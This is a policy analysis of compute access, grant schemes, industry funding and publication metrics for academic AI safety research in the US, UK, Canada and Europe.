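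CSET estimated the first six resources at 5,000 H100s. They supported over 800 projects in a little more than two and a half years, or roughly 300 a year. If those projects had had all six resources to themselves, each could have used about 17 H100s for a year. They shared the machines with other users, so the average was probably well below that.

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is now making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure, according to Government Executive (2026). NSF has given the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026), the centre will coordinate the organisations that supply computing, build a single website for applications, train and support users, and take over suitable functions from the pilot.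 This could solve some of the problems that Gil and Jha describe, especially for researchers who have never used a supercomputer. But the award pays for organisation and services, so any additional GPUs have to come from other programmes or partners.

One of those programmes is a $100 million scheme for state and regional hubs, which NSF announced in August 2026. NSF expects to make about ten five-year awards of $4 million to $12 million each, with no more than one per state or region. NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) bars hubs from spending the awards on computing, data, software, storage, networks or cloud services. Each hub is a consortium of universities that has to raise money for these from its members, state governments, companies or philanthropists. NSF pays for coordination, technical staff, training and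 new course material.

Khandelwal and colleagues quote $250,000 for a machine with eight H100s. At that price, a cluster of 400 H100s would cost $12.5 million, slightly more than the largest NSF award. A consortium that wants to build one would therefore have to find at least as much money as it gets from NSF, and would also have to pay for electricity. States with rich universities or generous donors should find this much easier. NSF does fund staff, including software engineers and specialists who help researchers use the machines, and universities are short of such people. The first deadline for proposals was 4 November 2026, so no hub will be able to affect research for some time.

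### The CREATE AI Act

NAIRR still has no basis in law. According to an NSF spokesman in FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*, the pilot kept operating after President Trump revoked the order that had created it. A later administration or NSF director could presumably close it as easily as it was started. The CREATE AI Act would make NAIRR harder to close by establishing it in statute. Under the bill, NAIRR would offer researchers computing, curated datasets, training and "structured access" to AI models, along with testbeds developed with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Model access could matter to safety researchers as much as the computing, depending on what companies agree to supply.

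Two senators from each party reintroduced the bill on 29 April 2026, and it went to the Senate commerce committee. The House science committee approved its own version 29–0 in June. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the sponsor, Jay Obernolte, argued that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. He is also drafting a broader bill that would combine NAIRR with much more contentious limits on state AI laws. In September, MeriTalk described the pilot as still lacking permanent status.

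Passing the act would not by itself fund any GPUs, because Congress authorises programmes and funds them in separate laws. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, a 2025 paper arguing for federal investment, pointed out that NAIRR was neither fully authorised nor fully funded. The operations centre and the hubs have added some funding, but most of it goes to people and services.

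### Public schemes outside NAIRR

Several other governments have directly bought large machines for AI research. Most of those in the table use Nvidia's GH200, which combines an H100-generation GPU with a general-purpose processor. The hardware figures are for late 2025.

| Scheme | Main hardware | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 GH200s, and Dawn in Cambridge, with about 1,000 Intel GPUs | British researchers and smaller companies |
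| EU AI Factories | 19 sites, including one at Jülich in Germany, whose JUPITER supercomputer has about 24,000 GH200s | Start-ups, small companies and researchers |
| Alps, Switzerland | More than 10,000 GH200s in Lugano | Swiss researchers and their partners |
| Empire AI, New York | A few hundred GPUs in Buffalo, with a larger machine planned | Member universities and institutes in the state |

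Isambard-AI alone is about as large as CSET's estimate of the American pilot's first resources. Britain has a fifth of America's population, so it may have considerably more computing power per researcher. Dawn is less convenient for many AI groups because it uses Intel GPUs, and most of the field's software is written for Nvidia's and takes extra work to move.

The schemes also differ in purpose. The AI Factories are partly an industrial policy, meant to help European companies build AI products, so a university group that studies failures in existing models is not their typical user. Empire AI, funded by the state, universities and private donors, resembles the hubs that NSF wants to encourage. In 2023, Britain promised its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, priority access to the national resource. The institute is a government body, so this helps academics only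 if they work with it.

In September 2025, ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a family of language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters trained on the Alps supercomputer. Few universities could do this alone. The three institutions published the training data and intermediate checkpoints as well as the final parameters. Safety researchers can use these to look for the origin of a failure in the training data, which is impossible with most open-weight models. Public compute can therefore help safety research even when it is used for a project with a different purpose.

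### A cluster for safety research only

The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind *Safetywashing*, runs a cluster reserved for safety research that outside researchers can use for free. It started in 2023 with 256 A100 GPUs. The Center reports that by the end of 2024 several hundred researchers had used the cluster and their work had led to around a hundred papers. These figures don't show how many of the papers would have appeared anyway using other hardware.

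If used constantly, the safety cluster's 256 A100 GPUs provide about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, enough for about 220 awards of 10,000 GPU-hours. An A100 has roughly a third of the peak speed of an H100, so the cluster is equivalent to about 80 H100s, or 1.6% of the capacity CSET estimated for the NAIRR pilot. If safety projects used more than 1.6% of the pilot's first resources, they got more compute there than the safety cluster could provide.

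Applicants to a reserved cluster don't have to explain to reviewers from other fields, such as physics, why a model's dishonesty matters, and the operators can set up the machines for the experiments that safety researchers usually run. However, one organisation decides what counts as safety research, so a professor who disagrees with the Center about which problems are important may have to look for compute elsewhere. Users also depend on the Center's ability to keep raising money.

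### How much public compute goes to safety research

There seems to be no published figure for the share of public compute that goes to safety research, in the United States or elsewhere. The available evidence consists of official priorities, project lists and grant records.

NAIRR's first call for projects, open until 1 March 2024, was mainly for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including ways to test and evaluate AI systems, as Dillon (2024) reported for the San Diego Supercomputer Center. According to the NAIRR Pilot's instructions, reviewers considered each proposal's fit with this theme, the team's experience and whether it could make progress soon. The first 35 projects still covered a mix of topics. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* mentions language-model safety and synthetic data for privacy, but also aquatic science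 and agricultural pests. This mix was consistent with the pilot's launch priorities, which included applications in health care and environmental sustainability.

Later calls were broader. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* lists AI methods for scientific discovery and open-source foundation models for specific applications first among its focus areas. Bates describes four research projects in detail, and only one is about the reliability of AI itself. Doctoral students at the University of Utah are testing whether compressed language models remain accurate, robust and trustworthy. The other three concern materials for energy storage, videos for deaf students, and proteins. NSF presumably chose these examples to appeal to the public, so they are weak evidence of the share of projects that study AI reliability.

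NAIRR's goals still include advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust", listed after faster discovery, a better-trained workforce and wider use of resources. The hubs are meant to help scientists use AI in their own fields, and NSF does not mention the safety of AI systems in any of the measures of success it lists for them.

The closest available estimate of safety research's share comes from NSF's research grants. The Federation of American Scientists found that about 6% of NSF's AI funding each year went to robustness and about 2% each to interpretability and fairness, despite official statements about the importance of trustworthy AI. If robustness and interpretability had the same combined share of NAIRR projects, they would account for about 64 of the 800. This estimate is rough because grants and computing awards go through different reviews, the early NAIRR calls favoured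 trustworthy AI, and much robustness research has little to do with the most capable models.

Safety research's share of projects would probably overstate its share of GPU-hours. Training linear probes takes minutes of GPU time, while training a new model of proteins or the climate may take hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. Ten interpretability projects could easily use less compute than one project that trains such a model.

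Someone could replace this guesswork with a real estimate fairly easily. NAIRR posts the title and abstract of every supported project and records how much each one uses, according to the copy of its rules at Granted AI, a grant-search service. Two researchers could classify 800 abstracts independently and report how often they agreed, which would matter for borderline cases such as the Utah project. To turn the count into a share of compute, they would need NSF to release the usage figures, at least as totals for each category.

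### Scrutiny, scale and capabilities

The main argument for public compute as a safety measure is that it lets people without a commercial interest examine what companies build. *Future of compute review*, a submission by AI governance experts to a British government inquiry, argues that whoever has large-scale compute determines which interests shape AI, and that more compute for academics would improve the scrutiny and accountability of commercial research. The experts wanted safety and security researchers to be among the main beneficiaries, and also suggested access to trained models through APIs.

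Whether public machines are large enough depends on what academics use them for. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) calls for universities to take a leading role in developing frontier AI, but no existing research cloud is large enough for that. Even JUPITER has only about 1.4% as much hardware as OpenAI. Scrutinising existing models takes much less compute. A few machines with eight GPUs each can run and fine-tune the largest open-weight models, and 10,000 GPU-hours is enough for many of the experiments in academic safety papers.

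Limited computing power is a more serious objection for failures that appear only in closed frontier models, but even with more GPUs, researchers would need the developer's permission to study them. Public schemes could negotiate this permission for many universities at once, and the CREATE AI Act's provision for structured access is a step toward this. Researchers are still not independent of the companies they study, since OpenAI and Anthropic contribute to the current pilot.

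Research clouds seem to serve mostly other sciences, which weakens any claim that money for NAIRR is money for AI safety. This is fairly easy to change. The pilot's first call shows that an agency can set safety as a theme without buying new hardware, and reserving a fixed share of GPU-hours for safety projects would be simpler still. Since most safety experiments are small, 5% of 5,000 H100s, or about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, could support more than 200 projects with 10,000 GPU-hours each. The biologists and climate scientists who now use those hours would lose them, and their work has obvious public value too.

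The objection that public compute may speed up AI capabilities is harder to answer. The same GPUs that run a safety test can train a stronger model, and building open-source foundation models was one of the pilot's stated focus areas. A university is unlikely to overtake frontier developers with a fraction of a percent of their hardware, but it might discover a more efficient training method on a small model that a company could then apply at a scale thousands of times larger. The hardware gap does not limit this kind of contribution and may even make it more valuable to the company.

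How much this risk offsets the benefits depends largely on which projects receive the compute. Reserving a fixed share for safety work, or favouring projects that analyse existing models over those that train new ones, would reduce the risk without excluding academics from large machines. But reviewers would have to distinguish safety work from other work, which is not always possible in advance. Robustness research, for example, can make a model both safer and more commercially useful.

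## Grants for academic safety research

Research clouds provide computing but usually leave salaries to the university, which covers much of them with grants. Government agencies, foundations and AI companies make grants for safety research, but they differ in what they pay for, how long the funding lasts and which topics they accept.

### What $500,000 buys

*The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, allows grants to cover equipment, software licences, cloud computing, travel and the salaries of people who work on the project. Grants can also cover overhead, which is the project's share of general expenses such as rent, administration and email servers. Applicants can claim overhead equal to 20% of their labour costs without further paperwork, or calculate their own figure for the institute to review.

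Suppose an American group receives $500,000 for two years on these terms. The cost of a doctoral student varies widely between universities, so assume $80,000 a year for stipend, tuition and health insurance.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two doctoral students for two years | $320,000 |
| Overhead at 20% of labour | $64,000 |
| GPU rental | $80,000 |
| API use | $20,000 |
| Travel | $16,000 |

The award pays for four researcher-years. It also pays for about 43,000 GPU-hours at the reserved-cloud price of $1.86 per GPU-hour, enough to run two or three GPUs continuously for the length of the award. The API budget would cover about half of the runs behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Each student-year costs $96,000 with overhead, so a group that funded one fewer could rent about 52,000 more GPU-hours. Replacing one student with a postdoctoral researcher at $110,000 a year would add $72,000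 and use nearly all of the GPU budget.

The overhead rate matters as much as any of these choices. Many American research universities have negotiated rates above 50% with the federal government, and these apply to most direct costs, not only to labour. At 55% of all direct costs, overhead would take $177,000 of the award. If the group spent the same amounts on GPUs, APIs and travel, it could afford only 2.6 student-years. The actual loss is usually smaller because universities do not normally charge overhead on tuition or expensive equipment.

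Some grant rules push groups towards renting GPUs even when owning them would be cheaper. Buying a machine with four A100s for $85,000 would provide about 70,000 GPU-hours over the two years, which looks better than renting. But the institute deducts whatever equipment is still worth at the end of a project and won't pay for long-term capital spending. If the machine lost its value evenly over five years, the grant could cover at most two fifths of the price, or $34,000, and the department would have to pay the rest.

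### American and British schemes

NSF ran its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with the foundation Good Ventures and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. NSF described the aim as basic research leading to safe and resilient learning systems, including autonomous and generative AI. In June 2024, NSF named 11 projects that would share $10.9 million, or about $990,000 each (Cooper, 2024). The last deadline in NSF's call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

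A possible successor is AI Forge, which NSF and the military research agency DARPA were planning in 2026. Granted AI reports that only universities would be eligible and that they would have to share intellectual property as open source. The agencies were still asking universities about their expertise and equipment in June, so research groups can't yet rely on the planned award sizes.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a much larger scheme, open to universities, non-profits and companies in any country. It started in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7.5% of all applications and 59% of those shortlisted. The announcement does not state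 how many of the 60 grants went to universities. Its examples include teams at Yale, MIT and Stanford, and LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Several of the grants support theory that needs little hardware. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what happens when designers make a system forget things. At Stanford, Ben Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E. Another Stanford team, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, needs more compute than these projects because it wants to test a training method. The method's behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what a model will learn.

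Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported that the project had £5 million in Amazon cloud credits for such experiments at its launch. Shared equally among 60 projects, that is about £83,000 each, or roughly 60,000 GPU-hours at $1.86 per hour. The credits probably buy fewer hours than that, because short-term rental tends to cost more than a long reservation. Even so, each share is larger than the average GPU allocation in ACCESS's biggest category.

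The scheme's future is uncertain. When the government announced the awards in February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. By August, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications were closed and the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. A professor who had planned to pay a student from the second round would have had to find other funding at short notice.

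The UK AI Security Institute had made smaller grants before. It gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to protect infrastructure and public services from AI-related risks, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Its Challenge Fund offered academics and non-profits between £50,000 and £200,000 for work on the institute's research priorities.

### Canadian and private schemes

Announced money can take a long time to reach researchers, as it has in Canada. The federal government gave C$27 million to a research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). The programme awarded C$2.4 million, or 9% of that sum, in its first year (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). This equals the total of the awards to ten Catalyst projects, which received C$100,000 each, and two larger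 teams, which received C$700,000 each to work on dialect bias and on fake evidence in courts.

CIFAR added about C$2 million in early 2026. Just over half went to eight projects in the social sciences and humanities (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). Four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project received the rest, at up to C$165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). These awards bring the total to about C$4.4 million for 24 projects, or 16% of the announced C$27 million. Spending a budget over several years is normal, but the announced sum is a poor measure of what Canadian groups had to work with in 2025.

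Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, made some of the largest offers in 2026. Its Science of Trustworthy AI call had a May deadline, and it planned to announce decisions in the summer. The research agenda starts with why safety-trained models still learn goals that fail in unfamiliar situations. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* describes a separate pilot for methods that detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models. Individual researchers and teams anywhere in the world could apply.

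Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also invited proposals directly in early 2025, when it opened a call for technical safety research in 21 areas. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, though this was planned spending and may differ from the amount awarded. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, and the organisation was willing to fund anything from API credits to a new research group.

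Adding up announcements can also count the same money twice. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million to distribute through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, so the money appears both as a philanthropic grant and as part of a government programme. CIFAR's four projects belong to both its own programme and the Alignment Project. It is also unclear how much the Alignment Project has awarded. In February 2026, the institute described £27 million as available, and it later described the same sum on its website as awarded. If all of it went to the 60 projects, the average was £450,000, though that may include cloud credits.

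### Short awards and long doctorates

Most of these awards are much shorter than a doctorate, which takes about four years in Britain and often longer in the United States.

| Scheme | Size of award | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 if the institute pays directly |
| CIFAR Catalyst, first round | C$100,000 | 1 year |
| Schmidt Sciences, Trustworthy AI | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million | 1 to 3 years |
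| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability | $300,000 to $1 million | 1 to 3 years |
| AI Forge (planned) | About $750,000 to $3 million | Up to 1 year |

*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) allows groups to pay doctoral students for work on a project but not for a full four-year PhD. Students cannot lead an application unless the university employs them. The cost rules also exclude training, because the institute expects teams to have the necessary skills. A professor who uses a one-year grant to take on a student therefore has to find several more years of funding, and a project that ends after six months may not fit into a thesis.

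Hiring is also difficult. The institute wanted projects to start about two weeks after both sides signed the agreement, and applicants objected that nobody could recruit a researcher that quickly. The institute replied that applicants could add recruitment time to their plans. A professor who already has a free postdoctoral researcher can still start sooner than one who is building a group. CIFAR's first Catalyst grants could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Split between two people, a grant would give each C$50,000 and leave nothing for compute.

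Payment rules also favour established institutions. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears after groups report on their milestones, so the university has to cover salaries first. For a grant of £450,000 over 18 months, that is about £25,000 a month. If the lead researcher changes university, the agreement ends.

Longer grants are better for students but harder to match to the pace of AI development. Cybench, for example, had been out for less than two years when Claude Opus 4.6 nearly solved it. A three-year grant to build a similar benchmark could outlast the benchmark's usefulness. Theory and research on mechanisms that many models share become outdated more slowly, and they are probably the best use of a long grant. Funders could also let groups change models and tasks during a project without a new application.

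The wait before a project starts makes this worse. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set deadlines of 10 September 2025 for applications and 19 November for decisions. The public announcement came on 20 February 2026, more than five months after applications closed, although successful applicants may have heard earlier. NSF also took about five months from its last Safe Learning-Enabled Systems deadline to its announcement. By then, model prices may have changed so much that a budget for API use is badly out of date.

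### Applications and topics

Grants don't cover the time researchers spend applying for them. The Alignment Project's first stage asked for only two statements of up to 500 words and a 200-word budget. If each of the 800 applications still took 20 hours, researchers spent 16,000 hours on them, or about 270 hours for every grant awarded. Only the 101 shortlisted applicants had to write a full proposal and a detailed budget, and each had help from a researcher at the institute. This design is sensible because most of the rejected applicants lost days instead of weeks.

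Funders also decide what counts as safety. Lowey reports that the Canadian programme would focus at first on known and emerging risks, not on the possibility of AI threatening humanity's survival. The programme's second Catalyst call, CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), was open only to projects led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities. A computer scientist with an idea for controlling very capable models would have done better to apply to the Alignment Project or Schmidt Sciences.

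Allen and Taufer worry that professors who need grants for promotion will study whatever is fundable instead of what they consider most important. Selection criteria can push researchers toward fundable work even within a broad topic. Applications to the Alignment Project had to be innovative and go beyond incremental improvements. That rule makes it hard to get money for repeating an experiment with more random seeds or repairing an old benchmark, although much of the evidence about small models and benchmarks depends on such work.

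Funders can also widen a field by setting topics. The Alignment Project invited people new to the subject, and its grants brought in economists and physicists who might otherwise have worked on something else. A grant scheme for maintaining benchmarks and repeating important experiments would also be useful, and its awards could be small because neither task usually needs much compute.

### US science budgets in 2025 and 2026

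NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year, although its total funding held steady. The success rate for applications fell from 26% to 19%, according to Allen and Taufer. If the money for new grants also held steady, the average grant grew by about a quarter. Allen and Taufer conclude that more of the money is going to fewer, larger efforts and to the universities best equipped to compete for them. Part of the drop in new grants may also be because NSF paid more multi-year grants in full at the start, which left less money for other grants that year.

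New professors have also lost NSF's Research Initiation Initiative, which supported early-career computer scientists and no longer has an active call. Large programmes with short deadlines favour groups that already have partners and administrative staff. For example, the Department of Energy opened a $293 million call for AI in science in March 2026 and gave applicants about six weeks for the first phase.

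The Trump administration asked Congress to cut NSF's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress approved only a small reduction. NSF also tried in 2025 to limit universities' overhead to 15% of direct costs, but a federal judge struck the limit down. Under that limit, the $500,000 award in the example would have paid for about 4 student-years instead of 2.6. The university would have had $112,000 less for buildings, administration and shared equipment, including the cluster the students might have used.

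The effect on safety research is hard to isolate. These changes did not end Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which had its last deadline a year before the administration took office. They may, however, have made a successor less likely. Safety researchers who apply to NSF's general programmes presumably face the same lower odds as everyone else. The British, Canadian and private schemes do not depend on Congress. If NSF grants stay scarce, the schemes open to Americans could attract more applications, which would lower the odds for other applicants.

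### Money from AI companies

Companies fund some of this research. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million) to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of its funds, and Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic also support it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a fund that awarded a total of more than $5 million to 11 recipients, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The recipients include the California Institute of Technology, for work on detecting biological threats, and Apollo Research. Google DeepMind and Google's charitable arm joined Schmidt Sciences and others in a 2026 call for proposals on the risks of many AI agents interacting. The call offered up to $300,000 or $1 million per project, according to the University at Albany's *Scaling AI Safety in Multi-Agent World*.

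These sums are tiny for the companies, though large for an academic department. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is about 0.015% of the rough $51 billion estimate for its hardware. A company could therefore become one of the main supporters of academic safety research at very little expense relative to its budget.

Researchers may avoid embarrassing the companies that pay them. A sponsor can cause this without altering any results, by funding harmless topics, asking to see papers before publication, or leaving researchers unsure whether criticism will lose them the next grant. Researchers who depend on companies for access have a similar incentive.

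A sponsor gives up much of its control when it pools its money with others' and lets someone else choose the projects. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported that OpenAI said its money would not "influence the existing process" for selecting projects. OpenAI also argued that outside teams can explore ideas that do not fit any one company's plans. However, the Alignment Project's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI's contribution became public months after applications had closed, so the company may never have had the chance to score them, but Anthropic was a partner from the launch. There seems to be no public evidence that any company used the rule to block a project.

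Publication terms are also less clear than they should be. The institute decides on restrictions case by case, depending on the source of the money and the type of project, and advises researchers to check with their funder before they publish. A guarantee that academics can publish without the sponsor's approval, after at most a short delay to fix security flaws, would address much of the concern and place almost no burden on the companies.

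The best evidence that funding affects findings comes from medicine. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored drug and device studies were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results on effectiveness, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. No comparable study of AI safety research seems to exist. The analogy is strongest when a company pays academics to evaluate its own model. It is much weaker for a mathematician with a grant from a pooled fund, whose theorem does not make any particular product look better or worse.

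Individual cases can't settle whether support from developers biases evaluations. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for example, reported unflattering results about expensive models despite receiving free credits from OpenAI. Researchers could test for bias by collecting evaluations of the same models and comparing the results of groups with and without money from the developer. They would have to account for differences in access, because a group that works with a developer may also run better tests. Evaluators would also have to disclose grants, free credits and early access, since any of these could give them a reason to stay on good terms with a company.

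## What publication counts show about universities and companies

Research produces mostly papers, so comparisons of universities with companies often start from publication records. Counting safety papers requires deciding where to search, which papers concern safety, and how to credit a paper whose authors work at different institutions. Four datasets differ in these choices, and the top-ranked institution depends on which dataset is used.

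### Samples and definitions

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or one of six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "alignment", "bias" and "testing", then had a language model check the matches. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 of them academic and 383 corporate.

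A 2026 tracker covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. A language model labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. The share of AI safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET, covers far more journals and conferences. ETO defines safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do what they are meant to do in real use, with minimal adverse side effects. CSET staff labelled articles by hand, and ETO then trained a classifier on their labels.

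The fourth dataset is much smaller. Doctoral students in the social sciences picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 that people in the field treat as essential reading, then mapped who wrote them with whom.

| Dataset | Papers | What counts as safety | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | 1,178 from 11 institutions | Finding or reducing harms before or after release, including bias, privacy and policy | Each institution, by its share of the authors |
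| Conference tracker | 2,328 from three conferences | Misalignment and risks from frontier models, but not fairness or truthfulness | The lead organisation, or every organisation with an author |
| ETO | Roughly 56,000 in English, 2019 to 2024 | Robustness, explainability, bias, alignment and monitoring, but little privacy or policy | Every organisation with an author |
| Co-authorship study | 200, picked by hand | Whatever practitioners treat as the canon | Institutions gain links when their authors write together |

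For 2019 to 2024, the tracker has 585 safety papers, so ETO's total is nearly a hundred times as large. Much of that gap comes from the number of venues, but the definition of safety matters too. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. They found 2,874 papers that used only safety terms, 2,959 that used only ethics terms and 609 that used both. Adding ethics nearly doubles the count. It probably also raises the universities' share, since Strauss and colleagues found that ethics and bias research was much more prominent in academic work than in corporate work.

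### Fractional authorship

Suppose a paper has three authors at Stanford, one at OpenAI and one at the University of Toronto. Its first author is a Stanford student, and 200 later papers cite it.

| Rule | Stanford | OpenAI | Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any affiliation | 1 paper, 200 citations | 1 paper, 200 citations | 1 paper, 200 citations |
| Fractional authorship | 0.6 papers, 120 citations | 0.2 papers, 40 citations | 0.2 papers, 40 citations |
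| Lead institution | 1 paper, 200 citations | None | None |

The any-affiliation rule counts a paper with authors at three institutions once for each institution, which favours institutions that collaborate widely. Fractional authorship avoids this by dividing each paper into equal shares that add up to one. But a student who ran every experiment then gets the same credit as a colleague who commented on the draft.

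Strauss and colleagues use fractional authorship for most of their results. In the example, they would drop Toronto's 0.2 because Toronto is not one of their 11 institutions. They also assign each author to a single employer, choosing one of the 11 if the author lists any of them. They would count a Toronto professor with a part-time job at Google entirely as a Google author, so companies get credit for some work by professors at universities outside the sample.

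The adjustment lowers the academic total from 795 papers to 438 and the corporate total from 383 to 255, so the ratio of academic to corporate papers falls from 2.1 to 1.7. The remaining 41% or so of the credit belongs to co-authors outside the 11 institutions, many of whom presumably work at other universities.

### Papers and citations

The universities have published more papers, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. For generative AI as a whole, the companies' papers averaged 78 citations and the universities' 22, after the adjustment for authorship.

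The corporate average combines companies with very different citation rates. Microsoft's papers averaged 32 citations, about the same as the University of Washington's 30, while Meta's averaged 196 and OpenAI's 278. A single paper can also greatly change the totals. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. That is more than MIT, Berkeley or New York University received for all their generative AI research in the sample. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by 73%.

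Strauss and colleagues found that, even after accounting for subject in a regression, a corporate paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the 1% most cited. But the regression did not account for whether a paper introduced a model or method that others later used. Researchers who build on a company's model normally cite the paper that describes it, so some of these citations reflect use of a product more than the influence of a safety finding.

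Papers with company funding are also cited more outside safety research. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined funding acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of papers with company funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Many papers with company funding have university authors, so these figures don't compare companies with universities. Companies may also choose to fund researchers who were already likely to be cited. Still, if company-funded papers are cited more throughout AI, a company's lead in safety citations is weak evidence that its safety research is better.

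The results in ETO's data depend heavily on the measure. According to its *Documentation*, ETO credits one full article to every organisation with at least one author, and counts an article as highly cited if it is in the top 10% for its year. These eight organisations are in the top ten for both all articles and highly cited ones in the data for 2019 to 2024.

| Organisation | Articles | Highly cited articles | Citations per article |
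|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 126 | 90.3 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 145 | 56.5 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 83 | 50.9 |
| MIT | 452 | 86 | 73.5 |
| Stanford | 445 | 93 | 71.1 |
| Berkeley | 412 | 87 | 84.4 |
| Google | 363 | 119 | 199.5 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 86 | 99.7 |

Carnegie Mellon wrote the most articles, and Tsinghua wrote the largest number of highly cited ones. Multiplying the number of articles by the average citations per article puts Google first, with about 72,000 citations to Carnegie Mellon's 58,000. A third of Google's articles were highly cited, and they received about nine tenths of its citations.

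The rankings also change between editions. In ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford were among the largest producers, and Google ranked first for highly cited articles. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* ranked Google first by volume and Carnegie Mellon first for highly cited articles. Google fell to seventh by volume in the newest edition.

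Each edition shares five of its six years with the one before, so real changes in research are unlikely to explain all of this. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations, which may explain some of Google's fall. More of Tsinghua's rise may be real, because articles with Chinese authors grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024. But ETO covers only articles with an English title or abstract, so it would miss much of what Chinese universities publish in China.

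### Lead organisations, fellowships and funders

The conference tracker counts both the papers an organisation is affiliated with and the papers it led. Google DeepMind is affiliated with 107 papers, OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. Google DeepMind led 42 papers, which puts it third behind MATS with 48 and Mila with 46. MATS is a fellowship programme that pairs newer safety researchers with experienced mentors.

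The lead-organisation rule works against companies, which count as the lead only if their own authors led the paper, whereas a fellowship programme can count even if it appears only in the acknowledgements. The compilers also say the model's labelling was deliberately lenient towards organisations other than companies, which inflated Mila's figure. A gap of a few papers between MATS, Mila and Google DeepMind therefore means very little.

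Fellowships make affiliation hard to define under any rule. Suppose a doctoral student at Toronto spends a summer with MATS, writes a paper with a mentor at Google DeepMind, and lists only Toronto as an affiliation. The tracker would probably list MATS as the lead. ETO would credit Toronto and Google with one article each. Strauss and colleagues would credit Google DeepMind with half a paper and leave the other half uncounted. No single answer is obviously right, because the university paid the student for most of the year, a charity may have paid for the summer, and the company contributed a mentor's time.

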